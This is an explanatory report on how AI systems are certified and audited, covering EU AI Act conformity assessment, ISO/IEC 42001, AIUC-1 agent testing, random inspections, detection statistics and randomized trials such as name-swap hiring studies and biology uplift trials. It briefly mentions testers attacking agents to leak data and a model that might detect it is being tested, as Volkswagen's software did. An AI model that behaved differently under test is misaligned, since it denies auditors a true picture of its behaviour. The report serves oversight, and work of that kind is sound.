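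A manufacturer in the last row can avoid outside assessment only if the product law offers that option and the manufacturer has applied standards covering all the AI requirements as well. The Omnibus clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

Even if a system's use is on the Annex III list, its provider can conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. Providers can therefore decide for themselves whether the assessment applies to them.

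When a notified body takes part, the check is far more demanding. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can see the data used to train and test the system, demand further tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. Mökander and colleagues point out that the Commission's original proposal also required the body to audit the quality management system periodically and give the provider a report on each audit. The certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for products.

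### Late standards and late assessors

As of December 2026, none of this is compulsory. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, citing the lack of standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. Both bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says it took legal effect on 14 October.

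EN 18286 changes only step 2 for the CV company, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces it with the sentence "This standard changes everything." The company can now follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but it gets no presumption that the software is accurate or that older applicants have a fair chance. Standards that deal more directly with the product are still being developed. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists risk management among the drafts and gives a total of 35 standards under development. Drafts on cybersecurity and logging went out for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) show.

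To speed up delayed AI standards, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to let them skip the final vote if national members responded well to the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the bodies would then address members' comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a flaw that a reviewer had already pointed out. The Commission's review before citation would be the main remaining chance to catch it.

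The designation of assessors is also running late. In about May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation under the AI Act might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and for them to assess all the medical AI that needs it. The Omnibus allows notified bodies that already work under product laws to assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also sets out codes for types of product, biometric system and underlying technology, so that each designation covers only the kinds of AI a body is competent to assess.

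These two delays make each other worse. A company selling face recognition may assess itself only if it can follow standards for every requirement. If those standards are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued substitutes, every such company will need a notified body, and there may be few of them.

Many systems will escape the assessment for a while. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. CV software launched in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without anyone having assessed it under the Act. A buyer would need to know the product's history to understand why it has no assessment.

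### ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that want an AI certificate now usually choose ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company states which controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the rest.

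The certifier first reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready. It then returns to check, through interviews and records, that staff do what the documents describe. The company must fix any major failure before getting the certificate, but needs only a credible plan for fixing a minor one. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires.

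Several large developers hold this certificate. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, covering four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Microsoft has one that covers Copilot products. A certificate is evidence only about the products it covers, not about the company's other products.

Even if a product falls within the certificate's scope, the certifier hasn't measured how it behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list dangerous capabilities that a model must lack. If a company decides that the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon is acceptable, the certifier mainly checks how the company reached that decision, not whether it was right.

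The certificate also gives a company little formal help with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably find EN 18286 easier to meet.

### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is an attempt to assess the product more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers also attack the agent itself, for example by trying to make it leak customer data or invent a refund policy. The certificate lasts a year, and testers must repeat their tests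 at least every three months.

For someone buying a customer-service agent, test results are considerably more informative than a management-system certificate because they are about the agent itself. But testers can only try some attacks, and a customer may connect the agent to tools or give it instructions that weren't in the test.

The start-up also arranges insurance for certified agents. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so it has a reason to make the tests hard, but it also earns more when more companies pass. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how much of the loss the start-up bears itself and on whether claims arrive quickly enough for it to learn from them, which they won't for rare catastrophes.

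| Mark or certificate | What somebody checked | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| CE mark after internal control | The provider checked its own system and documents | That any outsider agrees |
| CE mark with a notified body's number | An outside body examined procedures and documents, and could test the system | That the system works well in uses or places the provider did not plan for |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier examined the company's AI procedures | That any particular model is safe, accurate or fair |
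| AIUC-1 | An auditor examined controls, and testers attacked the agent | That the agent resists attacks nobody tried, or behaves the same in another setting |

None of these shows that a company has met its duties under the new American laws on frontier developers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't rely on certificates either. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

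### Is a certificate worth having?

Certification is most useful to small buyers. A large bank can send its own experts to question an AI supplier, but without certificates a small dental practice would have to rely on the sales brochure. One audit by a competent certifier can serve thousands of such buyers, which is much cheaper than each of them commissioning a bad one. Even a modest standard also screens out suppliers that have no procedures at all.

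Certificates help sellers too. The CE mark allows a product to be sold throughout the EU, so the CV company doesn't have to satisfy a separate authority in each country. Customers may demand a certificate even where the law doesn't require one. In *AI Gatekeepers*, an analysis on a University of Oxford law blog, Langenbucher finds that AI laws rarely require audits, but expects market pressure to lead companies to use outside checkers anyway.

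Certificates help buyers compare companies less than they first appear to. Two companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have met the same standard, but one may have included its whole business and the other a single product, with different controls. To compare them, a buyer must read each company's scope and list of controls, which is the work the certificate was supposed to save. Test results under a shared product standard would be easier to compare.

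One objection is that the industry largely writes its own standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined the membership of the European committee that drafts the AI standards. By its count, 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group later complained to the Ombudsman. When it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

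In its defence, the Commission says it supervises the process. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it can refuse to cite a standard. But it also describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based", and accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard matches the law. This limits its supervision, because when the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a lenient standard and a strict one could both match it, and the committee chooses between them.

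Companies do need to help draft the standards, since they employ many of the people who understand the technology. The consumer organisation ANEC also helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the public can't judge the balance of interests without knowing who the experts work for. The Ombudsman took up the complaint and asked the Commission to act, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Publishing affiliations and minutes would cost little, but it wouldn't change who can afford to send an engineer to years of meetings.

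Box-ticking is harder to assess, because a company that follows its procedures thoughtfully looks much like one that only fills in the forms when seen from outside. Management-system certificates are the most vulnerable to it, and a certifier that checks whether a client's risk assessment is any good may lose that client to a less demanding certifier.

Langenbucher argues that it can be rational for new AI certifiers to please clients with overly positive certificates, because they have no established reputation to lose. Financial auditors have built their reputation over decades and risk it whenever they approve bad accounts. She calls the problem "captured auditing". The European breast implant scandal and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised similar fears about checkers being too close to the companies they check.

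She also describes an expectation gap, in which the public assumes a certificate covers more than the certifier checked. Even the standards bodies encourage this assumption. The announcement about ANEC says that for consumers EN 18286 "means stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard may well lead to stronger safeguards, but an applicant wrongly rejected by the CV software could understandably assume that somebody had tested it for fairness.

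Langenbucher argues against strict liability for certifiers, at least for now. Under that rule, even a careful certifier would have to pay when a system it certified broke the law. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled definition in AI, so a certifier could not know in advance what it was guaranteeing. The expectation gap would also lead to lawsuits over matters the certifier never agreed to examine, and certifiers would protect themselves with excessive checks.

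She proposes independence and accreditation rules modelled on those for notified bodies, and something like an audit committee to connect each client's board, lawyers and engineers with the certifier. Certifiers would also publish their methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a compact certificate or score. Publishing the methods would help regulators and rival certifiers a lot. I worry more about who will read the compact score than about what it leaves out. The dental practice will see the score and skip the methods, so the expectation gap could grow.

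 A plain line on the certificate naming what nobody tested would probably do more for that reader.

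## What does choosing inspections at random add?

Staff can tidy up for a yearly audit if they know when to expect it. Inspections at random times take away that warning. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a trial of such inspections in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a badly overfished species, every September. The trial randomly varied whether inspectors visited street markets on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10am, or at times that sellers couldn't guess. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake. Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls selling it by about 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable visits cut it by 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

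Some sellers hid the hake in a cooler, and others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones, because sellers learned the loopholes faster. That is plausible, but the difference they measured could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

Air pollution follows a similar pattern. Some American air monitors run only every third, sixth or twelfth day, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published on its website. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on days when monitors on a six-day cycle were off. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), estimated that fine-particle pollution rose by about 9% on average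 when monitors on a three-day cycle were off. It estimated a rise of about 4% when monitors that normally ran every day were off, so the published schedule can't be the whole explanation. The inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating, but recommended restricting access to the schedule, and the EPA agreed.

### When is it worth breaking the rule?

Surprise only helps if getting caught costs something. A firm that weighs nothing but money complies when:

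gain from breaking the rule < chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an AI developer could save $10 million by skipping some safety tests that the law requires.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does skipping the tests pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| $50 million | 30% | $15 million | No |
| $5 million | 100% | $5 million | Yes |

In the last row, the law caps the penalty below the gain from breaking it. Even under constant inspection, the developer would come out $5 million ahead after paying the penalty. The size of the penalties in state laws such as Illinois's therefore matters as much as how often inspectors check.

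In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) apply a version of this condition to India's data protection law. In their illustration, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a failure could cost it the maximum fine of 2.5 billion and another 1 billion in lost reputation. With a 15% chance of suffering both, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Any chance above roughly 3% would make the expected loss larger than that cost. They conclude that a regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. This follows from their numbers because the fine is 25 times the cost of complying, but it wouldn't follow for a developer that could earn billions by releasing a model a few months early.

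A regulator can make up for a low cap on fines if it can also take away what the developer gains by skipping the tests, for instance by ordering it to withdraw the model until it has run them. Then even a modest fine leaves the developer worse off if detection is certain. But the developer may keep what it earned before the order, and a withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened.

The condition also oversimplifies how a company behaves. Many people at AI developers care about safety for its own sake, and some violations are mistakes rather than calculated choices. A check can still help by bringing those mistakes to somebody's attention.

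### How much can a partial check find?

Auditors rarely have time to look at everything. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an auditor who inspects only some of a company's controls will eventually catch one that is deficient:

1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

Here n is the number of controls, m is the number the auditor inspects each time, d is the chance of noticing the deficiency when inspecting the right control, and c is the number of audits. With 20 controls, 8 inspected each time and d = 0.8, the auditor has a 40% chance of picking the deficient control and an 80% chance of then noticing the problem, so the chance of catching it in one audit is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance of missing it in all three of three audits is 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.314, so the chance of catching it within three audits is about 0.686.

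Random selection only works if the auditor draws a new sample each time. An auditor who inspected the same eight of twenty controls every year would almost certainly find a deficiency among them within three years, but would never find one among the other twelve. A company that knew which eight to expect could neglect the rest without the audits detecting it.

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the frequency of audits matters less than the detection rate within each audit (d). Their figures don't really support this. Raising d from 0.8 to a perfect 1 lifts the chance of detection over three years from 0.69 to 0.78, while auditing twice a year instead of once lifts it to 0.90. Their argument about cost is stronger, since automated checks can raise d very cheaply.

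The two formulas can be combined. If a single audit has a 0.32 chance of catching a violation and the company expects no other check, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain to deter the violation.

Random samples can also show how common violations are. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of a model's conversations at random and finds no violations. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence level is three divided by the number of conversations sampled, provided none contains a violation, so a sample of 300 would support only a limit of 1 in 100.

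The calculation assumes that every conversation was equally likely to be selected, that the draws were independent, that the violation rate stayed constant during the period, and that the auditor would have recognised any violation. An auditor who recognises only 80% of violations has to raise the limit to about 1 in 800. If the developer left its largest customer's conversations out of the pool, the auditor has learned nothing about that customer.

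A violation rate below 1 in 1,000 may also be far too high. At ten million conversations a day, it would allow almost 10,000 violations daily. For the gravest risks, the average rate hardly matters, because one conversation that helps somebody build a weapon could do more harm than all the others. Auditors have to look for those failures by attacking the model themselves, since they could sample ordinary use for years without finding a serious attacker.

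### Do random inspections make workplaces safer?

The best evidence on random inspections comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (margin of error about 2% to 18%), and their cost fell by 26%.

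The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses. Levine, who presented it to a congressional subcommittee, reported that employment grew slightly more at the inspected firms, though not by a statistically significant amount. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study can't rule out a sizeable loss of business.

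The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the companies' own logs. Inspectors often tell companies to keep better logs, so a workplace can look more dangerous after an inspection only because the company records more of its injuries. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it judged its inspections by the number of incidents developers report.

Levine slightly overstated the study's rigour when he told Congress that his team had analysed the inspections like a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's CLEAR, which grades research on labour policy, rated the evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. CLEAR was still confident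 that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

A later study of federal inspections fixed the main weakness, because the researchers had the real lists. According to the appendix to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used employers' injury reports to draw up a list of about 3,500 dangerous workplaces each year, and a second list of about 7,000 with the next-highest injury rates. Each local office entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Employers didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

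The size of the effect depends on the analysis. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped to fund the study, reports the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, in which selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually reached. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the published paper, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a 9% reduction over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The gap probably comes partly from the longer period and partly from how the analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery, about a quarter of which were inspected in the next few years anyway. A modest benefit seems likely, but the 9% estimate is less certain than its match with the California figure suggests.

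Both studies compare workplaces that inspectors visited with workplaces they didn't, so neither can show whether the possibility of a visit made everybody more careful, which is the effect the deterrence condition is about. If it did, the uninspected workplaces became safer too, and the studies understate the benefit of inspections.

### More inspections, few extra penalties

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspection at a random group of industrial plants. New teams made the extra visits, and each morning they received a random list of plants to inspect. Compliance rose only slightly.

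Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper covers 960 plants, about half of which were in the group with extra inspections. Plants in that group were inspected 3.24 times a year on average, against 1.40 for the others. Independent surveyors later found that 61% of pollution readings at the other plants were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised this share by about 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Average pollution did not fall significantly.

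Inspectors found many more ordinary violations in the group of plants with extra inspections, but almost the same number of extreme polluters (plants that exceeded a limit at least fivefold). There were 35 in that group and 33 in the other. The regulator already knew fairly well where to look. It visited half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

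They attribute the weak result to poor targeting, but the penalties probably mattered as well. The regulator mostly saved its harsh penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme polluters. A plant at twice the limit could expect more letters after the extra inspections, but not a much higher chance of closure. Under the deterrence condition, detection has no effect without punishment. When surveyed, the plants also reported less than half of the increase in inspections, and a company can respond only to the risk it perceives.

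### Why regulators mix the two

Gujarat's regulator made no use of its staff's knowledge when it chose plants to inspect by lot. A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. A regulator oversees 1,000 firms and can make 100 inspections. It has received complaints about 100 of the firms, and 30 of those are breaking the law. Among the other 900, 45 are breaking it. Inspecting the firms with complaints would reach 30 lawbreakers, while inspecting 100 firms chosen at random from all 1,000 would reach seven or eight on average.

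If the regulator visits only the firms with complaints, it finds 30 violators. If it draws its 100 visits at random from all the firms, it should expect to find seven or eight. But under the targeted plan, the other 45 violators face no risk of inspection, and the regulator never learns that they exist.

With 80 visits to firms with complaints and 20 random visits to the rest, the regulator should find about 25 violators. It misses five violators it would otherwise have found, but learns roughly how common violations are among firms that nobody complains about. Twenty visits is a small sample, so the estimate will be rough in the first year and better after several. The random visits probably won't deter many violations, because each firm without complaints has about a 2% chance of a visit, so the penalty would have to be 45 times the gain to deter a violation.

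OSHA mixes targeting and chance in another way. It uses injury rates to decide which employers go on a list, then chooses at random which of them to visit. The lists depended on honest injury reports, so OSHA audited a random sample of employers' reports against their original logs and fined those who had misreported. Separately, it targeted some employers who hadn't replied or had reported suspiciously few injuries.

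A lottery also protects against favouritism. A local official can't spare a friend or pursue an enemy if software chooses whom to inspect, and a company can't easily claim that the regulator targeted it for political reasons. This protection disappears if inspectors are allowed to skip names they don't like.

Random inspections can also improve later targeting. Because OSHA had picked workplaces by lottery, Johnson and colleagues could estimate where a visit prevented the most injuries. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose workplaces. In a 2024 article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they acknowledge that such predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness. A regulator that relied entirely on these predictions would also stop collecting the evidence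 from random inspections that it needs to tell whether the predictions still work.

### What to draw at random at an AI developer

Most of this evidence comes from regulators that oversee thousands of companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so randomly choosing which one to inspect achieves very little. If a regulator can afford to visit only two of them each year, a larger budget would help more than random selection. But each developer has far more records, model versions and test results than anyone could read, and the regulator can choose at random which of those to check.

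Suppose a developer promised to test every version of its models, including those only its own staff use, but skipped the tests for five of the 50 versions it made last year. An auditor who draws ten versions at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, and drawing 20 raises the chance to 93%. If the developer chooses which versions to show, it can leave out all five.

A random draw can't select a version that is missing from the list, so the auditor should compile the list from computing records where possible rather than rely on a summary from the developer. The developer should hand over the complete list before the draw and produce the chosen records quickly afterwards, because a week is long enough to fabricate convincing minutes of meetings.

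An auditor could also check on randomly chosen days which safeguards are running, or buy access to the model as an ordinary customer, much as the undercover shoppers in Chile did. The developer then couldn't give the auditor special treatment, because it wouldn't know which customer was the auditor. Buying access mainly works for products on public sale. An auditor would need the developer's cooperation to check a model that only the developer's staff can use.

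Test questions are perhaps the easiest thing to choose at random. If an auditor keeps a secret collection and uses a random part of it each time, a developer can't simply train its model on the answers. The collection has to be large, because the developer may see every question the auditor sends to its servers. Random selection doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect emissions tests.

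Auditors shouldn't choose every inspection at random. If an employee reports that managers overruled the safety committee in March, the auditor should read the March minutes and randomly select which other months' minutes to read.

### A worked case: deleting personal data from a model

People in the European Union can ask a company to delete their personal data. If the company has trained a model on the data, erasing the original file isn't enough, because the data still influence the model. Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning tends to make the model worse, so a company has a reason to do it half-heartedly.

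Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses how much influence to leave behind, which they write as ε, with zero meaning complete removal. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and the company fails if it fails any of them. It then pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly, so it also loses what it gained by cutting corners. In the main version of the model, the chance of detection is:

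1 − e^(−mε)

If the company leaves a little influence behind, say ε = 0.1, one test has less than a 10% chance of catching it, while ten tests have a 63% chance. This assumes that the test is the best possible and that errors are independent between tests. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of the same model may go wrong in the same way, in which case the later tests add less.

Failing a company over a single bad result also risks punishing innocent companies, which the main analysis leaves out. Lin and colleagues describe 5% as a common setting for how often a test wrongly fails an innocent company. At that rate, a company that had removed everything would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests. A real auditor would have to repeat failed tests before imposing a fine.

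They find that an auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. More requests make honest unlearning more costly, so the company leaves more of the data's influence in the model, which is easier to detect. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, and the auditor wants to maximise its income from fines minus the cost of testing. Their formula then gives between four and five tests when ε is 0.5, for a 90% chance of detection, and about two tests when ε is 2, for a chance of around 97%. Running fewer tests saves the auditor money, but it does little for the people whose data are still in the model.

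Lin and colleagues also prove that an auditor is always better off announcing the number of tests in advance than keeping it secret, because the company can respond only to a number it knows. This is consistent with the evidence from Chile, where fish sellers benefited from knowing when inspectors would come. The auditor in the model announces only how many tests it will run, and could still choose the dates and the deletion requests at random. For example, a regulator could tell every developer that it will check 50 deletion requests a year without telling them which 50.

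The auditor can be "better off" even when less data is deleted, because its payoff also includes income from fines. If it gives enough weight to that income, announcing leads it to run fewer tests, and the company removes less data. Lin and colleagues ran their simulations on a model with only 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, so the direction of their results is more useful than the exact numbers.

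According to Lin and colleagues, data protection authorities in the EU can already inspect AI systems, and authorities including France's carry out unannounced inspections. An unannounced inspection needn't be random, since the authority may have picked its target after a complaint. Some proposals include random checks, such as those for re-examining New York's hiring audits and for inspecting large data centres, but it isn't clear that any AI law in force requires an authority to choose targets or samples by lot. If an authority can already demand a developer's records, it probably doesn't need a special rule to draw lots for which ones to request, but it is more likely to need explicit legal powers to turn up without warning.

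## When can a randomised trial test whether an AI system meets a legal duty?

Randomised controlled trials can test what an AI system causes, such as whether a hiring tool turns people down because they are Black, or whether a chatbot makes it easier to produce a virus. Random sampling can help an inspector check a developer's records, but those records can't show these effects.

Suppose 60% of patients recover after taking a new drug. Many of them might have recovered anyway, so the drug may have done nothing. In a large enough trial, random assignment makes the treated and comparison groups similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. A large difference in recovery is then probably due to the drug. Ideally, neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug, since hope can change what people report.

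### How drug approval turns a trial into a legal test

American law makes the trial part of the legal standard. A company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and the statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes three phases of trials before approval:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
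|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a dose that people can tolerate | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and refine the questions | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients | About 25–30% |

On these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

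The company must choose its primary endpoint, the main outcome it will measure, before it sees the results. The usual threshold is a result that a useless drug would produce by luck no more than 2.5% of the time, though the FDA may relax or tighten it (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). A company that measured twenty unrelated outcomes and reported only the best one would have about a 40% chance of passing this threshold with a useless drug (1 − 0.975²⁰).

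The company runs the trial, but the FDA reviews the plan first and can stop the trial, and its own doctors and statisticians examine the data. For a long time the FDA normally wanted two such trials, but in February 2026 its leaders made one the default, as The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published that June, explains that the company must support a single trial with confirmatory evidence from other sources.

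Checks continue after approval, because even 3,000 patients are too few to reveal a rare side effect. The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5* that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it goes on sale. The agency collects reports of problems and can add warnings, and the company needs the agency's permission to change the drug's formulation, label or dosage strength.

### Matched applications

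Trials are best suited to testing duties under discrimination law, because those duties are comparative. A landlord, for example, must not treat two people differently because of their race. The Los Angeles Times' *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool* describes how the US Justice Department trained pairs of home buyers to be as alike as possible except in skin colour. If a seller showed the house to the white buyer but told the Black buyer it was no longer available, the department had much stronger evidence than a refusal alone would have provided. The housing industry objected that private agencies couldn't sue on the word of testers who didn't want a home, but courts repeatedly accepted the method.

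Testing is now routine in housing enforcement. The Department of Justice's *Fair Housing Testing Program* reports that the department has resolved 111 cases of systematic discrimination since 1992 with evidence from its own testers. Non-profit groups carry out most tests, according to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and investigations that include them are more likely to end in the victim's favour.

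Researchers can't randomly assign skin colour to testers, so two testers with different skin colours may also differ in ways their trainers missed. On a written application, a researcher can change only the name. In a 2004 experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

The method suits AI even better because a researcher can give a model the same résumé twice and compare the answers, whereas a recruiter might notice the duplicate. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with fourteen language models and 6,006 real American job advertisements. They made four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, drew the names at random from lists of distinctively Black and white names, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

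GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the same answer to both candidates in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier experiment found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, at 108 big American companies. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Several favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues point out that a bias in either direction fails the requirement of equal treatment.

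These results wouldn't settle a case against an employer. Each model had a single standard instruction and could answer only yes or no, whereas an employer buys a product with its own instructions and scoring. Such details can change the results substantially. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a name-swap study by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. A useful test for that case would have to run on Workday's software, set up as its customers use it.

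The law also has to specify how large a gap is unlawful. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.6 points, which a judge might or might not consider unlawful. Swapping names can't detect every kind of discrimination. A tool that marks down anyone with a career break would treat résumés that differ only in name the same, but could still reject far more women than men. Comparing hiring rates, as New York City's bias audits do, is more likely to reveal that.

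### What people can do with an AI model

For severe risks, the question is usually how much a model helps somebody do something dangerous. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by giving the model to one group of people but not another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards switched off, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

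Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial can't show that the models gave no dangerous help, because too few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the margin of error ran from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did tend to get further through the tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the likely benefit at about 1.4 times, also with a wide margin of error.

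The result is probably out of date too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

The choice of task matters at least as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A regulator who had chosen that task would have been far more alarmed than one who relied on the laboratory trial.

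### Keeping a group without AI

Trials of programmers show that comparison groups are becoming harder to find. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which the evaluation group METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development, summarises the results for 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. This is a strong argument for running trials instead of asking people how much a tool helped.

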